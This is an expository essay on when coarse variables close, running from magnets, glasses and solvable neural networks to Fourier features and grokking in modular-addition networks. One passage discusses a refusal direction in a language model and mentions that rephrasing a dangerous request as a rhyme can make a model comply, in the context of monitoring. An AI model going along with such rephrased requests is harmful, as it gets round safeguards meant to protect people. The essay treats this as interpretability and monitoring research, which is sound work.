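Let G be the law that connects a coarse variable to some behavior, and let T_irr be the set of changes that physical theory classes as irrelevant to G. Freeborn calls the variable an effective variable if G holds under every change in T_irr, and a proxy if any of those changes breaks G. Experiments cover only part of T_irr, so showing that a variable is effective also requires an argument about the rest. An effective variable's value can still change. For example, magnetization is still the right variable for a magnet even though it falls as the magnet warms.

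Researchers have to fix T_irr independently of the tests. Otherwise they can excuse any failure by declaring afterward that the change was relevant.

For the magnet, the range comes from its universality class, the set of systems that approach the same fixed point under renormalization. The class of the two-dimensional Ising model includes some gases and alloys as well as magnets. Its members are two-dimensional systems in equilibrium, with short-range interactions and an order parameter that has up-down symmetry. Physicists can check these properties before they measure any exponents, so measurements could have disproved the claim that all such systems share the same exponents. Within the class, weak couplings between more distant spins are irrelevant, as is the shape of the grid. Adding random local fields or strong long-range couplings can take a system out of the class.

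Freeborn's case for certifying the learned magnet variable combines this range with a result about the learning method. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, studied the compression that minimizes

I(block; h) − β I(h; E).

The first term penalizes any detail that h keeps, and the second rewards information about the environment. When β is small, the best h keeps nothing. Gordon and colleagues showed that once β passes a threshold, the best h depends on the block only through its most relevant quantity in the renormalization sense, provided the buffer is wide. In the Ising magnet at its critical temperature, that quantity is the magnetization along the block's edge, which is consistent with the edge-heavy weights that Koch-Janusz and Ringel found. The recovered exponent and the dimer result are then checks that the method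 works in practice.

None of this requires anyone to recognize the learned formula as majority rule. Freeborn concludes that physicists could have certified the variable even if they couldn't inspect the formula. The argument seems sound, but it depends on a theory of magnets that physicists had completed decades before the experiment. The magnet example shows that a variable can be certified without being identified, but not how to do this in a field that lacks such a theory.

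### Why softness does not pass yet

Glass physicists disagree about whether there is a true glass transition at all, and some explain the slowdown mainly by how mobility spreads from one region to the next, which leaves no controlling role for local structure. So nobody can say with authority across which materials, densities and preparation methods the barrier law should hold. Testing it only on materials where softness already works would be circular. Physicists can't work out the answer from the physical meaning of softness either, because they can compute this weighted sum exactly but haven't identified it with density, stress or any other familiar property.

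The fitting procedure can also misestimate the barriers while predicting well. Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2024), in *Machine learning that predicts well may not learn the correct physical descriptions*, built a toy model in which they knew every particle's true barrier. With a million training examples and clean inputs, the classifier recovered the barriers almost perfectly. With a thousand examples, it underestimated their size by nearly 15 percent, but its predictions were still 94 percent accurate, one point below the best achievable, and all the usual straight-line plots still looked right. When Swain and colleagues added inputs that were only correlated with the true causes, the classifier gave some weight to those too and underestimated the barriers even with a million examples.

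They also found a partial remedy, which is to repeatedly remove the input with the smallest weight and refit. The spread of the inferred barriers is greatest when only the true causes remain, so a researcher can look for that peak without knowing the true barriers.

Freeborn says that softness is uncertified, not refuted. The toy model tests how researchers infer barriers; it doesn't show softness failing under a physical change where it should still hold. One way forward would be a renormalization theory of glasses with its own universality class. Another would be a theory of the mechanism that predicts in advance, for instance, that changing the density will shift the distribution of softness but not the form of the barrier law. The theory would then have to pass that test and others like it. Physicists have begun to build models in which softness sets each particle's barrier, but Freeborn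 thinks their intended range is still too unsettled for them to count.

### Which changes should a law about features survive?

Freeborn expects the same problem in models of turbulence and in the collective variables that chemists use in molecular simulation. Extending the criterion to features of neural networks is an inference from that argument. Finding a direction in a language model's activations that predicts whether the model will refuse a request would count as prediction, and perhaps as discovery. To certify the direction, a researcher would also need a list of changes under which the law connecting it to refusals should still hold. The obvious candidates are changes to the random seed, the order of the training data, the width of the network and the wording of the prompt.

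Changing the seed covers two cases. In one, a researcher who found the direction with a sparse autoencoder reruns the autoencoder from a new seed. This doesn't change the language model, so a law about the model should still hold, but the second run may return different features. In a companion paper on the dimer model, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues ran their algorithm 500 times at each temperature and got many different filters. Symmetry explained the differences. At low temperature, for example, several different pairs of filters identify the same four ordered arrangements of rods equally well. Dictionaries of features also differ between seeds, but researchers have no comparable theory for identifying which differences are harmless.

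Training the language model itself from a new seed is a bigger change. Some of the resulting differences are harmless, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output the same. But a new seed or a new shuffle of the training data may also lead training to a different solution, and no general theory predicts when that will happen. Sorting the data, for example by putting all the French text last, could well change what the model retains.

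Whether a variable is irrelevant depends on the law being considered. Under the scaling rules that Simon and colleagues describe, network width hardly affects the best learning rate, but it may matter for features. A wider layer can store the same features with less overlap, which could change how one feature's value depends on the others.

Safety researchers would most like a guarantee about prompt wording, but it's easy to ask for the wrong one. If rewriting a dangerous request as a rhyme makes a model comply, a good refusal variable should change too. The law fails only if the variable still indicates refusal while the model complies. A variable that passes this test could be useful for monitoring, even though the model is unsafe.

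Researchers can write down a list of changes before they run any tests, which stops them from revising it to suit the results but doesn't show that the list is right. Exact symmetries such as neuron swapping justify a few entries, and the rest are mostly educated guesses. Network features are therefore closer to the glass's softness than to the magnet's coarse spin.

The learning method also offers less support. Researchers train sparse autoencoders mainly to reproduce activations using few features at a time. The dimer experiment showed that a network trained to reproduce its data can fill its coarse variables with a conspicuous but irrelevant pattern. Sparse autoencoders are a different kind of network with far more capacity, so they may not fail in the same way. But they have no counterpart to the proof by Gordon and colleagues, so it is more important to test such methods on networks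 where researchers already know the right variables.

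## Small networks whose training follows a few summary variables exactly

For some small networks, theorists can derive the right coarse variables from the training rule instead of searching for them with a learning algorithm. These networks are too simple to do anything useful, but anyone can check, line by line, whether a summary can replace the weights.

### The closure condition

Training changes the weights θ in small steps. If the steps are small enough, theorists can treat the change as a continuous motion called gradient flow,

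dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

where L is the network's error. A coarse description replaces θ with a shorter list of numbers z, computed from θ. But the rate at which z changes depends on θ, which contains details that z leaves out.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* that a smooth summary z follows a closed equation, dz/dt = G(z), if and only if dz/dt is the same for all weight settings that share the same z. Two networks with the same z but different dz/dt are therefore enough to refute closure.

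### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight w and then by a weight a, and the input is always 1. The output is u = aw. If the desired output is 2 and the error is ½(u − 2)², gradient flow gives

da/dt = (2 − u)w and dw/dt = (2 − u)a,

and therefore

du/dt = (2 − u)(a² + w²).

Wang and colleagues compare two networks, one with weights (1, 1) and the other with weights (2, ½). Both output 1, but the output u rises at a rate of 2 in the first and 4.25 in the second. Integrating the equation shows that the first takes 0.74 units of time to reach an output of 1.9, while the second takes 0.47. The output therefore doesn't follow a closed equation, because its current value alone doesn't determine how fast it will improve.

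The missing quantity is K = a² + w², which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights. (With several inputs, K becomes a matrix called the neural tangent kernel, which some coarse theories reduce to its entropy and trace.) Its own rate of change is

dK/dt = 4u(2 − u),

which contains only u. The pair (u, K) therefore closes, but it saves nothing, because it replaces two weights with two other numbers.

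The saving comes from a quantity that training never changes. The two terms in the derivative of a² − w² cancel, so this difference keeps its starting value, λ. Since K² = λ² + 4u², K is no longer a separate unknown, and

du/dt = (2 − u)√(λ² + 4u²).

Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) derive this square root in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* without assuming a particular error function. Changing the training task changes only the factor (2 − u). Following training now requires only one changing number, u, and a constant, λ, measured from the initial weights. Like the variables that Guttenberg and colleagues warned about, λ is perfectly predictable because it never changes, but it is still informative because it affects how fast the network learns.

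If the two weights start out equal, λ is zero, K = 2u, and u alone obeys

du/dt = 2u(2 − u).

The weights are unlikely to start exactly equal, but starting them small has nearly the same effect. If both start positive and no larger than 0.001, λ is at most a millionth. Once u has grown to 0.001, replacing the square root with 2u causes an error of less than one part in a million.

In linear networks with several inputs and outputs, the weights form two matrices, and the natural coarse variable is their product, which determines every output. Marcotte and colleagues show that the starting weights must generally meet a balance condition, a matrix version of a fixed λ, for the product's current value to determine how it changes during training. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, classified which starting weights give this exact closure in networks whose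 hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output. If the starting weights are drawn from any continuous random distribution, the probability of exact closure is zero, except with a single input and a single output, where it is one.

Tao's strict standard for closure requires a single law for how the product responds to every possible error function. Closure fails if two training tasks can take the network from the same starting weights to the same product, but the product then responds differently to further training depending on which task was used. The cases that matter for a practical theory are approximate closure and a simpler description for one particular task, and Tao points out that the result doesn't rule out either.

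### Modes of deep linear networks

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found conditions under which a large linear network splits into many copies of the two-weight network. A linear network has no nonlinear function between its layers, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Its training is still nonlinear, because the layers multiply each other.

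The analysis starts from the correlations between inputs and desired outputs in the training data. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, separates these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its strength s measures how strongly the two are correlated. In data about living things, for example, a strong mode might distinguish plants from animals, and a weaker one might distinguish birds from fish.

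Now suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and that, at the start, each mode uses its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes then never interfere. Each has one number a for its connection into the hidden layer and one number b for its connection out, and these obey the two-weight equations with s as the target. If a = b, the learned strength u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

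where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The time needed to go from u₀ to u is

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 2 reaches half its final value at t = 1.90, and a mode of strength 1 does so at t = 3.45. The weaker mode stays below a tenth of its final value until t = 2.35 and passes nine tenths at t = 4.55. A network can therefore seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve quickly, although the equation has no threshold.

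Saxe and colleagues tested the theory on a task with 32 inputs and 1,000 outputs. With 32 hidden neurons, the network has about 33,000 weights, which the theory replaces with at most 32 mode strengths. They started the simulated network from small random weights, which don't keep the modes separate, but its learning curves stayed reasonably close to the predictions. Competition between modes mainly caused some delay. A network with a nonlinear function in its hidden layer behaved similarly, although they warn that this probably depends on the task.

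A mode's learned strength is a collective variable, because weights throughout the network contribute to it. The mode's input pattern is also a feature, in the sense of a property of the input. But the theorist finds the modes by analyzing the training data, without looking inside the network. Interpretability researchers usually have to start from the network instead, because a language model's training data are far too complicated to split into modes this way.

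### Overlaps between a student and a teacher

Nonlinear networks need another kind of variable. In the mid-1990s, Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* studied a student network that learns to imitate a teacher network with fixed weights. Both networks have one hidden layer, and training changes only the weights into the student's hidden layer. Each step uses a new random input and adjusts those weights to bring the student's output closer to the teacher's.

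Write J_i for the list of weights into student unit i, and B_n for the weights into teacher unit n. The coarse variables are the overlaps

R_in = J_i · B_n and Q_ik = J_i · J_k,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If each B_n has length one and the teacher's units are uncorrelated, a student unit that has fully learned one teacher unit has an overlap of 1 with it and 0 with the others. R therefore measures how far each student unit has learned each of the teacher's features.

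These few numbers are enough because a hidden unit responds to an input only through one weighted sum. When each input has many random components, the weighted sums of all the units follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The correlations between the sums determine this distribution, and these correlations are the overlaps, including the fixed overlaps among the teacher's units. The student's average error and the average change in each overlap are both averages over this distribution. With many components, random deviations from these averages become negligible, so the overlaps' current values determine how they change.

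A student and a teacher with three hidden units each have nine values of R and six distinct values of Q, no matter how many weights the student has. Saad and Solla followed such a student through training. At first, all its units become alike, and every value of R settles near 0.26. The error plateaus at 0.0203 in the limit of a small learning rate. This plateau is unstable, because tiny differences left over from the random start grow until each student unit specializes in one teacher unit and the error falls toward zero.

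Theorists call all the overlaps order parameters. The closest match to magnetization is the difference between a student unit's largest overlap and its others, which is zero while the units are interchangeable and nonzero once they specialize. The random initialization determines which student unit comes to match which teacher unit, much as a small fluctuation determines whether a cooling magnet points up or down. The pairing doesn't affect the output, because all the student's units contribute to it equally.

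Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, later proved that the equations are correct when the number of inputs, N, is large. The expected gap between the actual and predicted overlaps is at most a constant divided by √N, so quadrupling the number of inputs halves the bound. They also compared the theory with single training runs of networks with 784 inputs. A student of this size with four hidden units has 3,136 trainable weights, and the theory predicted its error very well from 26 changing overlaps.

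The equations also give a less obvious result about students with more hidden units than their teacher. When the teacher's answers contain some noise and the learning rate is small, the final error is proportional to

L + M/√3,

where M is the number of teacher units and L the number of extra student units. The extra units have nothing to learn, so they only pick up noise. With a four-unit teacher, adding four extra units raises the final error to about 2.7 times what it was. This holds when only the first layer learns. When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers, larger students did as well as smaller ones or better.

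Closure here depends on using a fresh random input at every step. If training reuses a fixed set of examples, then even for simple one-layer students, the changes in the overlaps involve new overlaps, weighted by the correlations among the training examples, and the changes in those involve still more, without end. The theory also requires knowing the teacher's weights. Nobody has a teacher network for English, so a researcher who wanted to measure overlaps in a language model would first have to discover the features to compare it with.

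### Fifteen moments for 720 parameters

Wang and colleagues get exact closure in a nonlinear network without assuming many inputs or neurons. Their network takes a single number x and has 240 hidden ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes wx + b, replaces a negative result with zero, and contributes to the network's output with weight a, so the network has 720 parameters. It learns to produce 0.65, −0.35 and 0.55 for the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

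They group the neurons by which of the three inputs turn them on. As long as no neuron switches on or off for any of the inputs, the errors push every neuron in a group in the same way:

da/dt = pw + qb, dw/dt = pa, db/dt = qa,

where p and q are sums over the current errors and are the same for the whole group. Now consider the product aw, as in the two-weight network. Its rate of change is

p(a² + w²) + q(wb).

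The group average of aw therefore changes at a rate that depends only on the errors and the group averages of a² + w² and wb. Repeating the calculation for each new average adds only the averages of ab and a² + b². The errors add no further variables, because the outputs at the three inputs depend only on the averages of aw and ab.

That makes five averages, or moments, per group. The network's neurons were in three groups, so fifteen numbers replaced 720. Wang and colleagues integrated the full equations and the fifteen-number equations separately, and the outputs differed by only about 10⁻¹³, roughly the computer's rounding error. A standard approximation that freezes the kernel K at its starting value became steadily less accurate over the same period.

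Networks with different numbers of neurons or different random starts follow the same equations and differ only in the initial values of their moments. In tests with 60 to 1,920 neurons and 36 random starts at each width, the deviation from the infinite-width limit shrank roughly as one over the square root of the width, as the theory predicts. Researchers would want a law about features to hold across these changes too, among others.

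The five moments describe training exactly only under limited conditions. The comparison covers a short period, from t = 0 to t = 0.17, during which no neuron switched. A neuron that switched would move to another group and take its values of a, w and b with it, and the averages don't contain those individual values. The five moments also depend on the ReLU being piecewise linear, and Wang and colleagues don't claim a similar closure for the smooth activation functions used in many language models.

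More training data would also shrink the saving. There are only fifteen moments because the network has just three examples to learn. A neuron of this kind is on either for all inputs above some threshold or for all inputs below it, so N inputs allow up to 2N − 1 groups of active neurons. With 73 inputs there could be 145 groups and 725 moments, more than the number of parameters.

### The cost of predicting the whole function

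The fifteen moments determine the network's outputs at x = −1, 0 and 1, but two networks with identical moments can still give different outputs at x = 0.5. Wang and colleagues asked how many numbers an exact summary would need to determine the output at every x.

The graph of this network's output is made of straight lines joined at kinks, one per neuron. For positive w, the kink is at x = −b/w, and the slope changes there by an amount proportional to aw. If the kinks are all in different places and none has zero size, changing one neuron can't cancel the effect of changing another, so the summary needs the position and size of every kink, which is two numbers per neuron. The remaining number is redundant because doubling w and b while halving a leaves the output unchanged. A smooth, exact summary of the whole function therefore needs at least two thirds as many numbers as there are parameters,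 or 480 out of 720.

The saving would be even smaller in a network with more inputs. A neuron with 784 inputs has 786 parameters, and the same rescaling makes only one of them redundant.

The bound applies only to exact summaries, so an approximate one might be much shorter. It also assumes that the parameters can vary freely. That assumption fails for the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, whose special starting weights confine each network to a small family of functions, so the mode strengths determine its whole function. But in general, a summary can't be exact, short and valid for every input at once, so anyone building a coarse theory has to choose what it should predict.

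The theories above predict different observables. The student's overlaps give its average error over all inputs but not its answer to any particular input, while the fifteen moments give the answers to three particular inputs. This supports one part of the scheme by Greenspan and colleagues, who ask the analyst to name the observable and an error budget before discarding any features.

The choice of summary variables can even determine whether a theory describes features. In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) studied an average over all possible weight settings of a network with one hidden layer, in which settings that fit the data better count for more. When the network's width and the training set are both large, a single order parameter calculated from the training data is enough to determine the predictions.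 These have the same form as the predictions of an infinitely wide network that learns no features.

However, training does change the hidden layer. For photographs of airplanes and cars, the distance between the two classes in the hidden layer peaks at an intermediate noise level, and the peak nearly disappears if the labels are random. We can ignore this change if we need only the network's predictions, but we need other variables to describe what the hidden layer has learned.

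### Closure when chance is involved

All the laws so far are deterministic, at least in the limit. Many systems are stochastic, and for these we can ask whether the coarse variables determine the probabilities of what happens next. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of closure for this case. The title refers to software because a program's behavior depends on the values of its variables and not on the electrons in the transistors.

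One of their examples is a box with two chambers and n gas molecules. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. The number of molecules in the left chamber, Z, falls by one with probability qZ/n and rises by one with probability q(n − Z)/n, regardless of which molecules are in the left chamber. With 40 molecules, there are about a trillion microstates but only 41 values of Z.

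Informational closure means that the full microscopic history predicts the future of Z no better than the history of Z does. In terms of mutual information,

I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z),

where X is the microstate. The gas passes this test, since knowing which molecules are on the left doesn't help anyone predict how many will be there later.

Microscopic histories can be grouped by the probabilities they give for the future of Z, and so can the histories of Z itself. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. Someone who wants to steer Z then only has to set Z, without controlling the finer details. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent, but they caution that the causal reading is only safe when X includes everything relevant.

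Computational closure compares the simplest machines that reproduce the microscopic process and Z. Each state of such a machine is a group of histories that predict the same future at the machine's own level. Z is computationally closed if merging states of the microscopic machine produces the machine for Z. For any Z computed from the present microstate alone, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse can fail. Some mergers work only while the system stays in its usual long-run distribution, so they can fail after an intervention that moves the system out of it.

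The machines also help detect variables that are informationally closed but trivial. Pure noise is informationally closed because nothing at any level helps predict it. But its machine has only one state, like the machine for a constant, so Rosas and colleagues class it as computationally trivial. This formalizes the warning by Guttenberg and colleagues.

They also apply the theory to Hopfield's memory network, where the weights are fixed and the activations change. Each stored memory is a pattern of +1s and −1s across the neurons. Let Z_μ be the overlap between the network's current state and memory μ. Because of how Hopfield networks store memories, the total input to neuron j is

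Σ p_μj Z_μ,

where p_μj is the value of memory μ at neuron j and the sum runs over all the memories. The overlaps therefore fix the probabilities of the network's next state, and so of the next overlaps. Which memory the network recalls depends on one number per memory, however many neurons there are. Here the coarse variables are features in the sense of directions in activation space, and they close.

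The Hopfield network is a special case because its learning rule builds the weights from the memories, so the right directions are known in advance. The theory is harder to apply to other networks. It assumes discrete states and statistics that don't change over time, but training steadily moves the weights away from their initial values. Rosas and colleagues also say the machines are difficult to estimate for large systems. A more practical test in a language model would be whether one layer's features predict the next layer's features as well as the full activations do.

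Symmetries can be used to find closed variables without estimating any machines. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proves that if a symmetry makes a group of states equivalent under a system's dynamics, then a variable that records only the state's group is closed. The paper tests this on a Hopfield network of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. Coarse variables based on the symmetries, such as which letter the network is recalling regardless of orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did.

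A network in training has a symmetry of this kind too, because swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. This symmetry gives a closed description, which is the list of neurons with their labels removed. For the network with 240 neurons, the list still contains 720 numbers, so the symmetry guarantees a closed description but not a smaller one.

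## Fourier features in a network that learned modular addition

For the solvable networks, theorists took the coarse variables from the training rule, the data or a known teacher. For networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, researchers first took a trained network apart to find its features, and only then tried to explain why training produces them. Few networks have been reverse-engineered so fully, so this is a good test of how much a description in terms of features can explain.

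### Adding with waves

The task is addition modulo a prime number P. The numbers run from 0 to P − 1 and wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. The network receives two numbers, a and b, as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3, and has to pick the symbol for their sum.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that their network turns numbers into angles. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/P. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of a point on a circle, and represents b in the same way. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

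cos w(a + b) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin w(a + b) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the score

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos(wc) + sin w(a + b) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Wrapping around takes no extra work, because a full turn brings the point back to where it started.

We can check this on 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, so that each number is a seventh of a turn from the next. The number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first identity gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, and the second gives −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. Those are the cosine and sine for the number 1, which is the right answer. The scores for all seven candidates, with a second frequency added, are:

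| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

A single frequency ranks the right answer first by only 0.38, and adding a second raises the lead to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more for larger primes. When P is 113, frequency 14 alone gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8. Frequency 35 gives that answer −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out.

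### Five frequencies out of 56

Nanda and colleagues used P = 113 and a one-layer transformer. Its four attention heads combine information about a and b, followed by a layer of 512 neurons. Those dimensions imply about 227,000 weights. Because k and P − k describe the same wave, there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The description therefore needs twenty numbers for the inputs (a cosine and a sine of a and of b at each frequency) and ten for their sum. The ten are features, meaning directions in activation space. Nanda and colleagues found these directions by working backward from the output weights. The activations along each one matched the expected cosine or sine of a + b, with 93 to 98 percent of the variance explained. The features at one stage therefore nearly determine the features at the next, which is approximate closure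 within the computation. The network outputs about 1.4 million scores in total, one for each candidate answer to each of the 12,769 possible sums. A formula with five fitted coefficients, one per frequency, explains 95 percent of their variance.

A good fit could still miss what the network depends on, so they also deleted parts of the output. They measured the effect by the loss, which is a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent, so the detail that the coarse description leaves out was making the network slightly worse.

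Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from run to run. Researchers usually can't say which differences between two trained networks are harmless, but here they can work it out from the arithmetic. Multiplying every number in a correct sum by the same nonzero q gives another correct sum. Modulo 7, for instance, tripling everything in 3 + 5 = 1 gives 2 + 1 = 3. The same multiplication turns frequency k into frequency qk. The task therefore has no preferred frequency, and a law about these networks should still hold when one set of frequencies is replaced by another.

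Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tested the pattern on 151 seeds, using a simpler transformer with P = 59. Most of the networks had three to five key frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values. They also checked whether each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights had the same main frequency, excluding neurons dominated by a constant term. In 100 networks every neuron passed, and in another 27 fewer than ten of the 512 neurons failed. The pattern fit the remaining 24 networks less well, with ten or more neurons failing in each.

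### Memorization first

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network had memorized the training set after about 1,400 passes through it, but test accuracy stayed low until around pass 10,000, then climbed quickly to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalization in 2022 and named it grokking.

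To find out what was happening during the delay, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the output except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do if it used only the final algorithm. Excluded loss is the loss on the training set after removing only the key frequencies, so it stays low as long as the network can rely on memorized answers.

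The two measures divide training into three phases. Up to pass 1,400, excluded loss falls along with ordinary training loss, so the network is memorizing. From then until about pass 9,400, training loss and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. The network is gradually switching to the trigonometric algorithm, though this can't be seen in its accuracy. Test loss drops sharply only in the third phase, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized answers disappear. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a standard training setting that steadily shrinks all the weights. The trigonometric solution remains because it needs smaller weights than memorization does.

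This account convincingly explains a sudden jump as the late result of a gradual change, but it has two gaps as a predictive theory. First, the measures depend on knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network, although they note that one could track all 56 instead. Second, the account has no equation for how the measures change. The networks from all five seeds finished memorizing at about the same time but generalized at different times, and Nanda and colleagues say they had no way to predict when the transition would come.

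The delay before generalization also depends more on the training setup than the features do. It disappeared with enough training data, and the network never generalized without weight decay or a similar form of regularization.

### Feature strength as an order parameter

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, had already built an effective theory for an easier task, ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. Their network assigns each number i a trainable position E_i and passes the sum E_a + E_b to a second part, the decoder, which names the answer. Suppose the training set contains two sums with the same answer, i + j = m + n. If the decoder never gives two different inputs the same answer, the network can fit both sums only if

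E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n,

which means that the four positions form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues assumed that training moves the positions so as to reduce the average squared violation of these equations, relative to the overall size of the positions.

With the numbers 0 to 3, for example, the sums 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2 force the four positions to be evenly spaced along a line. A network also trained on 0 + 3 will then get 1 + 2 right without having trained on it, because the decoder receives the same input for both. If the training set contains too few equations, other arrangements fit equally well and the network need not generalize.

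The fraction of possible parallelograms that have formed works like an order parameter. It is near zero when the positions are random and one when they are evenly spaced. The theory predicted a sharp change once the training set contained about 40 percent of all sums, and in trained networks the number of steps needed to form 95 percent of the parallelograms changed abruptly at the same point. The theory also gives a rate λ at which the slowest deviation from even spacing dies away, so the delay should be proportional to 1/λ. It correctly predicts shorter delays with more data, but the predicted number of steps agreed only qualitatively with experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that the theory's omission of the decoder could explain the difference. They also found that the positions in a transformer trained on modular addition formed a circle just as it generalized, but the 40 percent prediction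 applies to ordinary addition.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treated modular addition more like a magnet. They considered a network trained with random noise for so long that its statistics stop changing, and asked how strongly a typical neuron responds to frequency k. Let Φ be the squared strength of that frequency in the neuron's weights from one of the inputs. At the solutions that matter, it is the same for both inputs. The probability of a given Φ is then proportional to exp(−P S), where their formula reduces to

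S = Φ − gΦ² + (γ/3)Φ³.

Here g grows as the training noise falls and shrinks as the network's remaining error falls, and γ is the strength of an added penalty on large weights. Because P is large, nearly all neurons have the value of Φ at which S is lowest. When g is small, S is lowest at Φ = 0, and no neuron has learned the frequency. As g increases, S develops a second minimum at a positive Φ, which becomes as low as the first when g² = 4γ/3. The most likely Φ then jumps from zero to a value well above it, which physicists call a first-order transition. The magnetization of the Ising magnet, by contrast, grows smoothly from zero.

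Only some neurons jump at first. Those that learn the frequency reduce the network's error, which lowers g again and keeps the two valleys level. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapor condensing into droplets, with each droplet relieving some of the pressure that produced it. For one set of parameters, they calculated that the mixed state begins when the noise level σ² drops to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and that the error falls by 30 percent in between.

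Those figures come from solving the equations numerically. Rubin and colleagues note that the predicted weights agree with the cosine patterns found in earlier experiments, but they ran their own experiments on another task, learning a cubic function of a single hidden direction. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The predicted transition occurred at a noise level of about 0.18 and became sharper as the networks grew, and the distribution of weights matched the theory well. The networks also learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas infinitely wide networks would need around half a million according to the theory for that limit.

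For modular addition, the theory supplies a clear order parameter but only a weak test. It also averages over all possible sums, which removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. Like the magnet equation, it describes the state a network settles into but not how the network changes over time, so it leaves out the thousands of training passes in which nothing seems to happen.

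### How one frequency takes over a neuron

More recently, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual neurons through training in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and P = 23. Each neuron's random initial weights mix all 11 frequencies, but by the end of training each neuron has only one. Its incoming weights for the number j then follow cos(wj + φ), and its outgoing weights follow cos(wj + ψ), where ψ = 2φ.

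The doubling has a simple explanation if the neuron squares its input, the case He and colleagues analyze. Squaring cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) produces a cross term containing cos(w(x + y) + 2φ), which is the wave in x + y that the task requires. The outgoing weights contribute most to the right answer when their phase ψ equals 2φ. During training, a frequency's strength grows in proportion to the cosine of the mismatch 2φ − ψ, and its phase turns toward alignment in proportion to the sine. The frequencies within a neuron don't affect one another while the weights are small, and the one that comes to dominate is usually the one that started out strong and nearly aligned.

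That analysis begins by writing the weights as waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) aims to derive the waves from the training data. If the first number is fixed at x, the list of answers for each possible second number is the numbers in order, shifted by x places. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so waves are the natural components for all these lists. The leading terms in the training equations depend on the data only through such lists, so they separate into independent equations for each frequency.

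Call a frequency's strengths in a neuron's first-input, second-input and output weights u, v and w. Once the phases are aligned, the equations are approximately

du/dt = Cvw − λu, dv/dt = Cuw − λv, dw/dt = Cuv − λw,

where λ is the weight decay and C is a constant set by the data and the activation function. Three strengths determine their own future with no help from the other frequencies. At first this saves nothing, because the strengths and phases of all the frequencies together contain as many numbers as the weights they came from. The description becomes short only when one frequency leaves the rest behind.

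If the three strengths are equal, each obeys dr/dt = Cr² − λr. With C = 1 and no weight decay (λ = 0), a frequency that starts at 0.20 reaches 2.0 after 4.5 units of time, while one that starts at 0.15 reaches only 0.46. The ratio between them grows from about 1.3 to 4.3. With weight decay, a frequency grows only if its strength exceeds λ/C, and otherwise it dies out. In these equations the strength of the leading frequency eventually becomes infinite, so they can describe only the early part of training.

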